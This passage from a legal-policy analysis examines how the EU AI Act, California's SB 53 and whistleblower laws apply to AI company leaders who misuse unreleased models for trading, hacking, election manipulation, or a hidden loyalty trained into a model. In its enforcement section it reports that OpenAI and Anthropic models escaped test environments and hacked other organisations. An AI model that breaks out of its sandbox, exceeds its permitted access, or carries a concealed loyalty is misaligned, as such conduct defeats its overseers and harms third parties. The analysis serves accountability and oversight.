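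It is less clear whether this provision covers output that merely affects someone in Europe. It would be strange to call an official a user of the output because the model hacked her email. But the company might itself be using output in the EU when its model sends an order to a stock exchange in Frankfurt or a political message to voters in France. Recital 22 refers to output intended for use in the Union, which fits both examples because the company chose the exchange and the voters.

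However, Article 2(1)(c) mentions only AI systems, not models. It could bring a California company under the act's bans on certain practices and its rules for high-risk systems, but not, by itself, under the duty to assess systemic risk. To apply that duty, the Commission would still have to show that the company had placed the model on the market. Its best argument would be the guidelines' example about internal processes.

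### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It changed parts of Articles 2 and 3, on matters such as product safety, personal data and small companies, but not the rules that determine when a model comes under the act. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* also describes new draft guidelines from the Commission on the classification of high-risk systems and the act's transparency duties.

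The Digital Omnibus made the AI Office the only supervisor for most systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, and the office's authority extends to the provider's own use of them. This suggests that lawmakers expected the act to cover some companies that use their own systems, although the provision does not mention systems that a company never sells.

For systems under its supervision, the AI Office can order a company to give it access and to keep records. It can also inspect business premises, but only in the EU. If leaders kept the system and its records in California, the office could ask for information but could not send its own inspectors there.

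### The four cases

The obedient-model problem that weakens SB 53 does not arise under the AI Act, because whether a model comes under the Act does not depend on how closely a human supervises it or how much damage it could do. The table assumes the developer is American and its leaders act from California.

| Case | If all staff, targets and customers are outside the EU | What could bring the model under the act |
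|---|---|---|
| Market | Not covered | Using the model to provide products or services in the EU |
| Hacking | Not covered | Breaking into the accounts of people in the EU |
| Political campaign | Not covered | Targeting voters or officials in the EU |
| Hidden loyalty | Not covered | Selling the model to any customer in the EU |

In the market case, whether the Act covers the model may change during the year. While the company only trades with its own money, it provides nothing to third parties, and losing money to a better-informed trader does not normally violate an investor's rights. Trading on European exchanges might bring the trading system under Article 2(1)(c), but probably not the model. Once the company enters other industries and sells to Europeans, the Commission has a much better argument that the Act covers the model. If the company uses the model to design a drug or run a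 delivery service, and could not offer the product without it, that use is essential for providing something to third parties. The company would then have placed the model on the market, even without offering the model itself to anyone.

The hacking case clearly affects people's rights, because breaking into officials' computers violates their privacy and an attack on a rival company would probably expose its employees' messages. If some of the victims are in the EU, the attack affects the rights of natural persons in the Union, as the guidelines' example requires. The company could object that a hacking campaign is not an "internal process", but this defence would be awkward because recital 97 exempts only purely internal uses. A better defence is that the company does not supply anything on the EU market by committing a crime from California. A court might accept this, since the act is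 essentially a law about products and other laws already punish hacking. If all the victims are American, the act almost certainly does not apply.

Whether the act covers the political campaign depends even more on the campaign's target. A campaign to install friendly officials in Sacramento or Washington has no connection to the EU. If the company tries to do the same in Brussels or Berlin, it may affect people's rights by using their personal data to choose whom to persuade, or by deceiving them about how to vote. The Commission could then use the same argument as in the hacking case. The act also classes systems meant to influence elections as high-risk, and Article 2(1)(c) could extend the rules for high-risk systems to one that the company runs from abroad. Those rules do not apply until 2 December 2027, and they would not cover a campaign to influence appointments instead of elections.

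The hidden loyalty case is the simplest, because the company sells the model. A sale to a government in the EU places the model on the Union market, so recital 97 is not needed. A sale to the US government does not place it on that market, but most developers also sell their main models to European customers, and one such sale is enough. The rules for models then apply whatever each customer uses the model for. But the act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a special version for a defence ministry might be outside the rules for systems.

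The executive in this case builds the loyalty into the model during development, before the sale. He could argue that Article 2(8) excludes everything the company did at that stage. On the Commission's view, this argument would not help him much, because the company always meant to release the model and its duty to assess systemic risk covers risks that come from development.

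## What the EU requires before a model is released

Once the AI Act covers a model, the developer must start assessing and reducing its risks well before release. These duties cover misuse by leaders better than SB 53's do, because they apply to cyberattacks and manipulation even when a human directs the model at every step. But no provision expressly requires a company to examine how its own leaders use its models. Those leaders also approve the company's safety plan and decide which risks are acceptable. The European Commission gets a detailed account of a model only when the company places it on the market.

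The main duty is in *Article 55* (RGPD), which requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's development, its placing on the market or its use. The article lists development and use separately from release, so a company cannot limit its assessment to what customers might do.

The act leaves the method fairly open. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) fills in the details with ten commitments. A company that does not sign the Code must still comply with Article 55 and show this in some other way. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a signatory can still break the law.

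*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic as signatories of the Code. Google also signed in 2025, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

| Step under the act or the Code | When it is due | What the AI Office receives |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Within two weeks of the model reaching the computing threshold, or of the company learning that it will | Evidence that the model meets the threshold |
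| Safety framework | Within four weeks of notification, and at least two weeks before release | The full text, within five business days of approval |
| Lighter tests | At points the company chooses, throughout the model's life | Nothing automatically |
| Full risk assessment | Before release, and again if the reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold | The results, in the Model Report |
| Model Report | By the time the company places the model on the market | The report, without redactions unless national security law requires them |
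| Serious incident report | 2 to 15 days after the company learns of its model's involvement | An initial report, then updates |

### What the Commission learns first

The Commission learns from a notification that a powerful model exists or soon will, possibly months before any customer can use it. California has no equivalent, so its officials may first hear of an in-house model from a summary of its risks. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has notified, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, a law firm's copy of the provision, but it would first have to find out about the model some other way. In a notification, the company only has to show that the model meets the threshold and does not have to state who will use the model or for what.

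The framework comes next, and it may reach the AI Office while the model is still in training. It must take into account the models a company is using, as well as those it is developing or selling. It describes how the company assesses risks, which levels of risk it will accept, what safeguards it will add at each level and who is responsible. The company must also estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest risk level any of them has reached so far.

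This lets the AI Office ask questions before a model is finished. For example, it could ask why a company's framework omits who can use an unreleased model without monitoring. But the Code does not require the framework to cover that point, and the company approves the framework under its own procedures, which its leaders usually control.

During development, the company must run lighter tests, which can be automatic, at "trigger points" that it sets in its framework. A trigger might be a certain amount of computing power used in training, a new stage of development or wider access for users. Leaders who let only a handful of people use a model could avoid a trigger based on access, but not one based on computing power.

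These tests measure what a model can do, such as whether it can break into well-defended networks. The result doesn't depend on who will use the model, so the tests can show that it would be dangerous in the chief executive's hands without anyone having to suspect him, but they don't show what he does with it.

### Which risks the company must assess

The act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, with a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which normally runs from the developer, through companies that build products on the model, to their customers. A developer's leaders could therefore argue that a model they keep to themselves has no such chain.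 The argument has some merit, but the definition requires only that the risk can spread, and Article 55 expressly includes risks from development and use. An in-house model that writes the code for a company's products, or helps to train its next model, is also part of a chain that ends with customers.

Every signatory to the Code must assess four specified risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Power accumulation is not among them, but cyber offence and manipulation are two ways of gaining power, and the Code's descriptions of them are not limited to cases where the model acts alone.

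Cyber offence covers models that enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for instance by making them more damaging. Harmful manipulation covers strategically distorting people's beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers". Neither description sets a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. The Code also lists "lawlessness" as a possible source of risk, meaning that a model acts without reasonable regard to the legal duties a person in its position would have. An obedient model that breaks into computers on a chief executive's orders would fit that description well.

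The company must also draw up its own list of other possible systemic risks. The Code's examples include risks to democratic processes, risks to economic security and "risks from concentration of power". None of the US state laws comes this close to naming power accumulation. But the phrase is one item in a long sentence that also covers illegal and hateful content, and the company decides whether its model creates such a risk. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the four specified risks and threats to fundamental rights as examples of large-scale harm, but not concentration of power.

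### Does the company have to consider its own leaders?

The Code gives several reasons to think it covers a developer that uses its own model to gain power. Its glossary defines use of a model as use "by the Signatory or other actors", so a company cannot exclude its own conduct from the assessment. The Code's objectives include protecting democracy and the rule of law, and signatories agree to interpret their commitments in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk. The Code also lists features that contribute to a systemic risk, including harm that a small number of people can trigger and changes that are difficult to reverse. Both features would be present if a company's leaders used a model to take power.

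However, the company writes the scenarios for its analysis, and the Code requires only an "appropriate" number of them. The Code does not require a scenario in which the company's own chief executive misuses the model. The company could examine cyber offence by imagining a criminal gang that tricks the model into helping, and manipulation by imagining a foreign government. The Code's wording on hacking, which mentions lowering the barriers for malicious actors, fits such outsiders.

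When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin for the chance that someone will get around its safeguards or deactivate them. It must also compare the risks with its safeguards in place to the risks of a model pushed to its full abilities. Even if the rest of the assessment considered only outsiders, a careful assessor would have to consider everyone who could remove the safeguards, including the company's leadership.

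The better reading is therefore that a company must consider misuse by its leaders as a foreseeable danger. This is much weaker than a duty to find out what its leaders are doing, because a company could thoroughly assess the danger of a rogue executive without ever checking its own chief executive's logs.

### Deciding whether to go ahead

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it makes such decisions, but the law has no general rule against using a model whose risks are too high. The EU's rule could in principle stop an executive from using an unreleased model.

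In practice, the company chooses its own risk levels, which must be measurable and based on what models can do, and decides whether a model has reached them. For a risk outside the four that the Code specifies, such as concentration of power, it may use another criterion if measurable levels are unsuitable. Leaders who wanted to keep using a model could set a lenient criterion and justify it in the framework. The AI Office can challenge that justification, but the Code sets no fixed limit for the office to enforce.

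Another weakness of levels based on capability is that they don't reflect who can use a model. A model that only three executives can use may be much more useful for gaining power than one with the same abilities that three thousand engineers use. The Code lists limiting access to vetted users as an example of a safety measure. That makes sense as protection against criminals and careless users, but if the executives do the vetting, it also helps create the exclusive access that worries Forethought.

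### Security against insiders

The security rules come closest to treating a company's leaders as a possible threat. A company must name the threats its security is meant to resist, including insider threats, which Samwald and colleagues define as hostile operations by people or models with access to sensitive resources. Their first example is "senior management". The rules apply throughout a model's life, until the company publishes its weights or securely deletes them, so they cover a model that nobody outside the company will ever use.

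Commitment 6 concerns unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. A chief executive who is permitted to use the model could trade, hack or run a political campaign with it without doing any of these. As under SB 53, leaders can mostly avoid the rule by giving themselves permission.

Some of the detailed measures would still hinder a company's own leaders. A company should give access to a model's weights only to people and software that require it, and review the list of those with access at least every six months. Few chief executives have a technical need for such access. A chief executive could order an engineer to act for him, but then at least one other person would know. The company should also run background checks on staff, train them to recognise and report insider threats, and test their integrity. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same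 purpose.

The measure most relevant to a hidden loyalty is a check of training data for signs of tampering, which is meant to prevent sabotage. If an executive secretly added examples that taught the model to favour him, this check might find them. It would work best if the people doing it did not report to him, but the Code requires regular security reviews by independent outsiders only where the company's expertise is inadequate.

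### Who inside the company is responsible

Commitment 8 covers internal governance in more detail than SB 53. Companies must specify who oversees risk management, who manages the risks, who monitors that work and who provides assurance that it is adequate. They must also give these people enough staff, money, computing power and information.

A company is presumed compliant if it adopts the arrangement described in the Code. A board committee or another independent body oversees risk management. Executives in charge of research or products manage the risks their work creates, and at least one executive with no responsibility for such work monitors them. An internal audit team, or an equivalent, supports whoever reports to the board on whether the risk management system works. A company that chooses a different arrangement would have to persuade the AI Office that it was suitable.

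This would make a secret scheme harder. In the hidden loyalty case, the executive might have to deceive a risk officer, an auditor and a board committee as well as his engineers. If the board knew nothing of the scheme, it could also act on what the officer, auditor or committee found.

But these people oversee the company's process for managing risk, and the Code does not assign them to review how individual executives use a model. The Code allows a board to have its auditor read the chief executive's logs, but a board that did not do this would not break any commitment. This oversight is weakest in a company with a controlling owner, who can usually replace directors and, through them, the risk officer.

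### The detailed report comes late

The Model Report is the document most likely to contain evidence of what leaders have done. Under Measure 7.1, it must describe how the model "has been used and is expected to be used", including in developing, overseeing and testing other models. It also covers the versions the company uses itself and how their safeguards differ, so it should mention any "helpful-only" version that staff keep for themselves. The company must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and attach any available reports from outside evaluators.

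The company does not have to provide any of this until it places the model on the market. The AI Office may accept a shorter interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the rest if it thinks the company is acting in good faith. In the market case, a company that released its model after a year of trading would have to describe the trading only then, when it already had the $20 billion. If it never released the model, it might never have to report at all.

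If the Commission is right that a company can place a model on the market by putting an in-house system into service, the report is instead due by the time internal use begins. The dispute over in-house models therefore also affects when officials learn the details.

For a model already on sale, the company must update the report if its reasons for accepting the risks no longer hold, for instance because the model's use has changed materially. An executive who started hacking with the helpful-only version of a released model could trigger that duty and the need for a new risk assessment, but only if the staff who write the report knew about it. Even without such a change, the company must send an update at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, with a few exceptions.

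### The four cases under these duties

The table assumes that the act covers the model and that the developer follows the Code.

| Case | Closest risk in the Code | Must the company assess it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | Concentration of power, economic security | It must consider it, but can conclude that it is not systemic | The company judges its own market power |
| Hacking | Cyber offence | Yes, even if a human approves every step | The chief executive may be the only person who knows |
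| Political campaign | Harmful manipulation | Yes, even if nobody is hurt | The company may consider only outsiders |
| Hidden loyalty | Loss of control | Yes, though the description fits imperfectly | Staff and outside testers may not find the loyalty |

Lawful trading is still the hardest case to bring under the rules. The company would have to consider concentration of power when it listed its risks, but it could reasonably argue that making money legally does not harm society. It might accept that $20 billion gave it a worrying amount of power, but the Code does not specify how much power is too much.

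The EU rules cover the hacking case much more clearly than SB 53 does. The company must assess the model's ability to help with large attacks, regardless of how closely a human supervises them. It must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. The final report must include the inputs that contributed to the breach, which in this case are the chief executive's instructions. He is unlikely to disclose them, but an engineer who found them in the logs would have a clear reason to report the attack.

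The political campaign falls under harmful manipulation if it aims to distort the beliefs of voters or officials on a large enough scale. Article 55 concerns risks "at Union level", so a campaign in California would not itself count as one. But the company must still assess whether the model could manipulate Europeans, and it probably could if it can mislead voters in California.

Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In the hidden loyalty case, the officials who bought the model do not reliably direct it, although the executive could object that one human does. The Code also lists deception as a possible cause of loss of control. Because the company sells the model, it must also complete the full assessment and normally involve independent outside evaluators, who should get the version with the fewest safeguards. The company must state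 in its Model Report which principles the model follows and how it ranks different instructions. A report that left out the loyalty would be false, even if the people who wrote it believed it.

### What the Commission can do, and has done

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the office can first demand documents and information, then evaluate the model if these are insufficient. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) adds that the office can require measures to reduce a risk and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of $20 billion would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

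A regulation that took effect on 10 August, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), lets the Commission access the weights, the source code and the computers that host a model when it evaluates that model. It also gives the Commission every level of access that employees have. The Commission can make the company switch off any logging that would record what its evaluators do, so experts could look for a hidden loyalty without the executive watching them.

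An evaluation would be less useful in the other cases, where the AI Office would need logs of who had used the model. The Code does not expressly require a company to log all internal use before release. Once a model is on the market, the company must monitor it in the systems it runs itself, which could include those its executives use.

The strongest sanction also does little against a company that uses its model only internally. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). These measures take a model off the EU market. Company leaders who never meant to sell the model would lose nothing, unless the Commission also restricted the company's other models or used its power to require safeguards on internal use.

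So far the Commission has relied on asking providers questions. Wilson Sonsini reports that the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues". According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used" (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Answers about monitoring could provide evidence about a company's leaders if officials asked about use inside the company as well as by customers.

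The first test of these powers concerns models that acted without permission. After OpenAI and Anthropic models broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations, the AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and asked for more information. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

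Soares writes that, according to the Commission, OpenAI has already failed once to submit a required incident report, after its models escaped from testing in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

The office also has limited staff for this work. Before its enforcement powers took effect, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Its independent scientific advisers held a special meeting in October on loss of control, the monitoring of models and AI that improves itself (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*). These topics concern models that escape their developers' control, and officials looking for such models could easily miss one that does exactly what its developer's leaders want.

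Lawyers dispute whether the Commission can act on the summer's incidents, because they happened during testing and the act exempts research. That exemption would do little to protect leaders seeking power, but the Commission would probably learn of a secret scheme only if someone inside the company reported it. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed the summer's incidents themselves.

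## What employees may report about their leaders, and to whom

An employee who discovers that a company's leaders are misusing an unreleased model may be the only person who can alert outsiders. California's SB 53 protects some employees, mainly when they report a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act itself. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, an older law, is more useful against leaders because it protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of state or federal law, which clearly covers the hacking case. In the market case the leaders break no law, so an employee who reported them would have no protection in California, and probably none in New York, Illinois or the EU.

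AI companies have given their staff strong reasons to keep quiet. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe an open letter of June 2024 in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about broad confidentiality agreements. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Most whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, but the risks the signatories feared were not yet illegal.

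### Whom SB 53 protects, and for which reports

The whistleblower rules in California's SB 53 form a separate chapter of the Labor Code, sections 1107 to 1107.2. As enacted, the chapter forbids a frontier developer from punishing a "covered employee" for certain reports, or from using a contract or policy to prevent such reports. A covered employee is one whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

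It is unclear how many people that includes. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the most detailed legal analysis of the chapter, suggests that a narrow reading would cover only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risk. A broad reading would add everyone who works on information security, because the chapter counts a theft of model weights as a critical safety incident if it causes property loss. Either way, the definition leaves out contractors and outside directors. It also leaves out most of the people who work closely with a chief executive, such as assistants and finance staff, who may be more likely than a safety researcher to notice what the chief executive is doing.

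One of the two things a covered employee can report is a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. But LawAI agrees that the definition of catastrophic risk excludes a cyberattack that a human directs, "no matter how large the scale".

The reference to public health or safety may also exclude some reports. An unsupervised attack that destroys $1 billion of property can meet the definition of catastrophic risk without endangering anyone's health or safety, so an employee who reported it might have no protection under this heading.

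The other thing employees may report is a violation of SB 53, even one that involves no danger. This is more promising for reports about leaders. If a company promises in its framework to log every executive's use of its models, and the chief executive has exempted himself, a covered employee can report the breach. Employees can also tell the authorities that their company has made misleading statements about its framework. LawAI notes that California law had never protected such reports before. But if the company promised nothing about its executives, there may be no violation to report.

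The employee may report to the Attorney General, "a federal authority", someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, points out that the act does not specify whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. The list omits journalists, the public, and OES, even though companies send their own incident reports to OES.

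A report to the right office may still achieve little. According to LawAI, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has not broken the law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks.

### Reports that accuse an officer or director

SB 53 also requires large developers to set up an internal process for covered employees to report the same two matters anonymously. The company must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. Independent directors could therefore learn of a scheme even if the chief executive did not want them to.

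A company's duty to share reports with its officers and directors does not apply to an officer or director whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. This is the clause in SB 53 that most directly addresses wrongdoing by a company's leaders. But it does not forbid anyone to show the report to the accused person, and the other officers and directors, who still receive it, could do so.

The exception also depends on the employee knowing whom to accuse. Suppose she finds that somebody is using an unreleased model through an account with no logging, but she cannot tell whose account it is. Her report does not allege wrongdoing by a particular officer, so the company must share it with all the officers, even if one of them is using the account.

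The act requires the reporting process to be "reasonable" but does not specify who should run it. LawAI warns that a company could give the job to its own lawyers, or to an executive who might be the subject of a report. The act also does not expressly stop a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. That would often be easy in a case of exclusive access, because few people could have made the report if a chief executive shared a model with only four others.

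An employee can use the internal process if she believes in good faith that something is wrong, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she also has "reasonable cause to believe" it. LawAI notes that someone with a sincere but poorly supported suspicion could use the process properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company fired her. This gap is serious when leaders hide what they do, because early suspicions will often rest on little evidence.

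### Proof and remedies

An employee who sues for retaliation must show that her report probably contributed to the company's decision. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps the employee because companies rarely admit to retaliation. For example, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company said her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised, and argue that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation.

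A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether refusing it would discourage other employees from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal. The court can also make the company pay a successful employee's legal fees. Luskin criticises the chapter for not mentioning back pay, compensation or punitive damages, although the chapter also lets employees use remedies from other state laws.

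The public penalty is small. LawAI puts the maximum at $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for breaking SB 53's other rules.

### How the legislature narrowed the protections

Early drafts of SB 53 protected far more people. According to the San Francisco Public Press, a non-profit news organisation, any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer could qualify. A later California Legislature analysis describes a version that protected only employees, whatever their jobs. Between 2 and 5 September 2025, amendments restricted the protections to covered employees and narrowed what they could report. The governor's expert panel had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties.

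State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told the Public Press that he could not recall details of the late changes. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the changes. He said that AI companies worried about their trade secrets, and that if too many people had protection, more people might use that protection unfairly against their employers.

This concern would be a good reason to limit public disclosures. It is a weaker reason to limit who can report under SB 53, because the act protects only reports to officials and to people inside the company. The narrowing also removed protection from some of the people best placed to discover a secret scheme. A finance chief or an independent director might see a payment or contract that no safety researcher would see.

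A covered employee can report a violation of the act, such as a missing executive log, before anyone has suffered harm. The Public Press article therefore goes too far in its criticism when it says that employees have protection only if harm has already happened or they predict a catastrophe. Most critical safety incidents do require harm, but the definition of that term determines who is a covered employee, not what she can report.

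### Section 1102.5, the wider protection

Section 1102.5 fills many of these gaps. It protects any employee with reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken a state or federal statute or a local, state or federal regulation. The opening text, quoted in Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5*, lets the employee report to any government or law enforcement agency, including OES and the FBI, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague who can investigate the problem. SB 53 expressly preserves these rights, so employees outside the safety team can also report violations of SB 53.

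The employee needs only an objectively reasonable belief, even if she turns out to be wrong about the law, according to *Labor Code § 1102.5, California’s Whistleblower Retaliation Law*, a guide by the employment law firm Work Lawyers. If the employer punishes her within 90 days of the report, the law presumes retaliation, and the employer has to rebut this. She can win reinstatement, lost pay and damages for emotional distress, as well as punitive damages if the employer acted with malice, oppression or fraud. Luskin found that SB 53's own chapter lacks these remedies.

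Section 1102.5 also protects an employee who refuses to take part in illegal activity. If a chief executive fired an engineer for refusing to help him break into a rival's network, the engineer could sue. But this protection doesn't stop a chief executive who can give the work to a model instead.

The section has other limits. It generally excludes independent contractors, although a company can't avoid the section merely by labelling an employee a contractor. It does not protect complaints that allege no illegality. It preserves protections for genuine trade secrets, and a developer could claim that nearly everything about an unreleased model is a trade secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act reduces this problem by giving immunity to anyone who confidentially discloses a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law.

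### Which of the leaders' acts would be illegal

Because section 1102.5 covers only suspected illegality, its value in each case depends on what other laws forbid.

The hacking case is the clearest. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and California's computer-crime law forbid breaking into computers without permission. Stealing a rival's trade secrets is a separate federal crime, and trading shares on stolen information could be securities fraud. The chief executive's close supervision of the model takes the attack outside SB 53's definition, but it also makes his guilt easier to prove, because criminal law would treat him as the offender and the model as his tool.

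In the hidden loyalty case, the training itself may not be a crime. But deliberately concealing the loyalty to win a government contract could be wire fraud, and a claim for payment under that contract could violate the federal False Claims Act. That act protects employees and contractors who try to stop a violation. It also lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and usually keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Another federal law protects employees of government contractors who report, among other things, an abuse of authority or a danger to public safety connected with a federal contract.

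An employee who discovers the loyalty during training, before the company has offered the model to any government, is in a weaker position. She may have to argue that a fraud is already under way. If the executive bypassed the approval rules in the company's framework, the employee could instead report that as a violation of SB 53.

Much of the political campaign could be lawful. The First Amendment protects a company's right to spend money on its own political messages and to lobby officials. Bribery is illegal, and so are corporate donations made directly to candidates for federal office. Election law also requires disclosure of many kinds of political spending. A 2018 California law forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to influence their votes. If the company's model posed as thousands of human voters before a California election, an employee would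 have good grounds to report it.

A campaign to influence appointments would be harder to report, because the bot law covers only votes in an election and lobbying law mainly requires disclosure. The choice of recipient also matters more here, because California elects its Attorney General, and a company that set out to install friendly officials might have helped elect him. Section 1102.5 lets employees report to federal agencies instead.

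Employees would have nothing to report in the market case. Securities law forbids manipulating prices and trading on information obtained in breach of a duty, but not drawing better conclusions than everyone else from public information. The company would break the law if it traded on confidential material that customers had typed into its products, but it does not do so in this case.

Antitrust law does not help either. The Sherman Act forbids monopolisation, but the US Supreme Court has long distinguished this from growth through a superior product or business skill. A violation requires exclusionary conduct, such as contracts that stop customers from dealing with rivals. A company may also generally refuse to sell its best technology to competitors. The leaders could therefore come to dominate several industries without breaking antitrust law.

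An employee might still find this alarming and tell the Attorney General. The company could then fire her without violating section 1102.5, and might enforce her confidentiality agreement.

### Two employees learn of the hacking

Suppose two employees in California each learn something about the chief executive's attacks on rivals and public officials. A safety researcher who monitors the company's internal models finds records of a model, run from the chief executive's account, breaking into a rival's network. A finance employee sees that the chief executive has charged the company for rented servers, and recognises their addresses from a news report about the attack.

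| Whom she might tell | The safety researcher's protection | The finance employee's protection |
|---|---|---|
| A manager or the head of security | Section 1102.5, and possibly SB 53 | Section 1102.5 |
| The company's anonymous channel | Section 1102.5, and possibly SB 53 | Section 1102.5, if the company lets her use it |
| The Attorney General or the FBI | Section 1102.5, and possibly SB 53 | Section 1102.5 |
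| OES | Section 1102.5 | Section 1102.5 |
| A journalist | No express protection | No express protection |

The researcher is a covered employee, so SB 53 might protect her, depending on what she reasonably believes about the attack. If the records show only the model's actions, she may have reasonable cause to believe that nobody was supervising it. SB 53 could then protect her even if the chief executive was approving every step, provided she could also point to a danger to public health or safety. If the records include his approvals, she can no longer reasonably believe that the attack was unsupervised, so knowing about his part in the crime weakens her protection under SB 53.

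Section 1102.5 protects her either way, because she has good reason to suspect a crime. Her best choice is probably the FBI or the Attorney General. The law also protects her if she tells her manager, but the manager ultimately answers to the chief executive, who could have the records deleted before an investigator arrived. The anonymous channel is also risky because few people can read those records, and the chief executive might guess who had reported him.

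The finance employee is almost certainly not a covered employee. She can still report to the same agencies under section 1102.5 and call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. Her difficulty is having enough evidence. The match between the servers and the news report probably gives her reasonable cause to suspect a crime, but an unexplained payment alone might not.

SB 53 does not require the company to let her use its anonymous channel. LawAI argues that if she can use it, section 1102.5 should protect her, because the people who receive such reports have authority to investigate violations. If the company is publicly traded and its leaders are hiding the scheme from investors, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may also protect her. This federal law covers reports of suspected fraud against shareholders.

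A contractor who found the same invoices would have much less protection. LawAI notes that frontier companies often use contractors for long engagements. It thinks some who work full-time for one company could persuade a court that they are employees, but few would want to risk their livelihood on that argument.

### New York and Illinois

New York's final RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. According to Cooley, an earlier version protected contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers as well as employees. Staff in New York now rely on the state's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law. LawAI identifies that law as broader than California's because it covers contractors and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if only one person might be hurt and no law has been broken.

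Section 740 normally requires an employee to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before she goes to a public body. One exception applies when she reasonably believes that telling a supervisor would lead to evidence being destroyed. An employee who suspected the chief executive would have a strong argument for this exception.

Illinois copied most of California's whistleblower chapter into its AI law and added the state's emergency management agency to the list of those who may receive reports. But the text from the Illinois General Assembly omits California's rules on the burden of proof and temporary court orders, creates no right for employees to sue, and does not mention retaliation in its list of penalties. A fired employee would therefore have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act. According to a summary on American Legal Blogger, the Attorney General has exclusive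 power to enforce the AI law, except for claims under that act.

The Illinois Whistleblower Act protects any employee who believes in good faith that her employer is breaking the law or creating a "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". It expressly names board members among the people she can tell, which is useful when all her managers answer to the person she suspects. From 1 January 2027 it will also protect good-faith disclosures of violations of the AI law. The new clause does not list recipients, so an employee could argue that it covers a report to a journalist.

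Neither state's standard would cover the market case or a political campaign that breaks no law, because neither economic dominance nor lawful campaigning is in itself a danger to public health or safety. The extra breadth would help most in the hidden loyalty case. An employee who learned that a model with a hidden loyalty would help run a power grid could report it as a public danger without having to show that more than 50 people might die in a single incident.

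### Reports to the EU's AI Office

The EU's whistleblower directive (2019/1937) requires member states to protect people who report breaches of certain EU laws. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended the directive to breaches of that act. The AI Office opened an online channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. People who report to an EU body this way have the same protection under the directive as those who report to a national authority.

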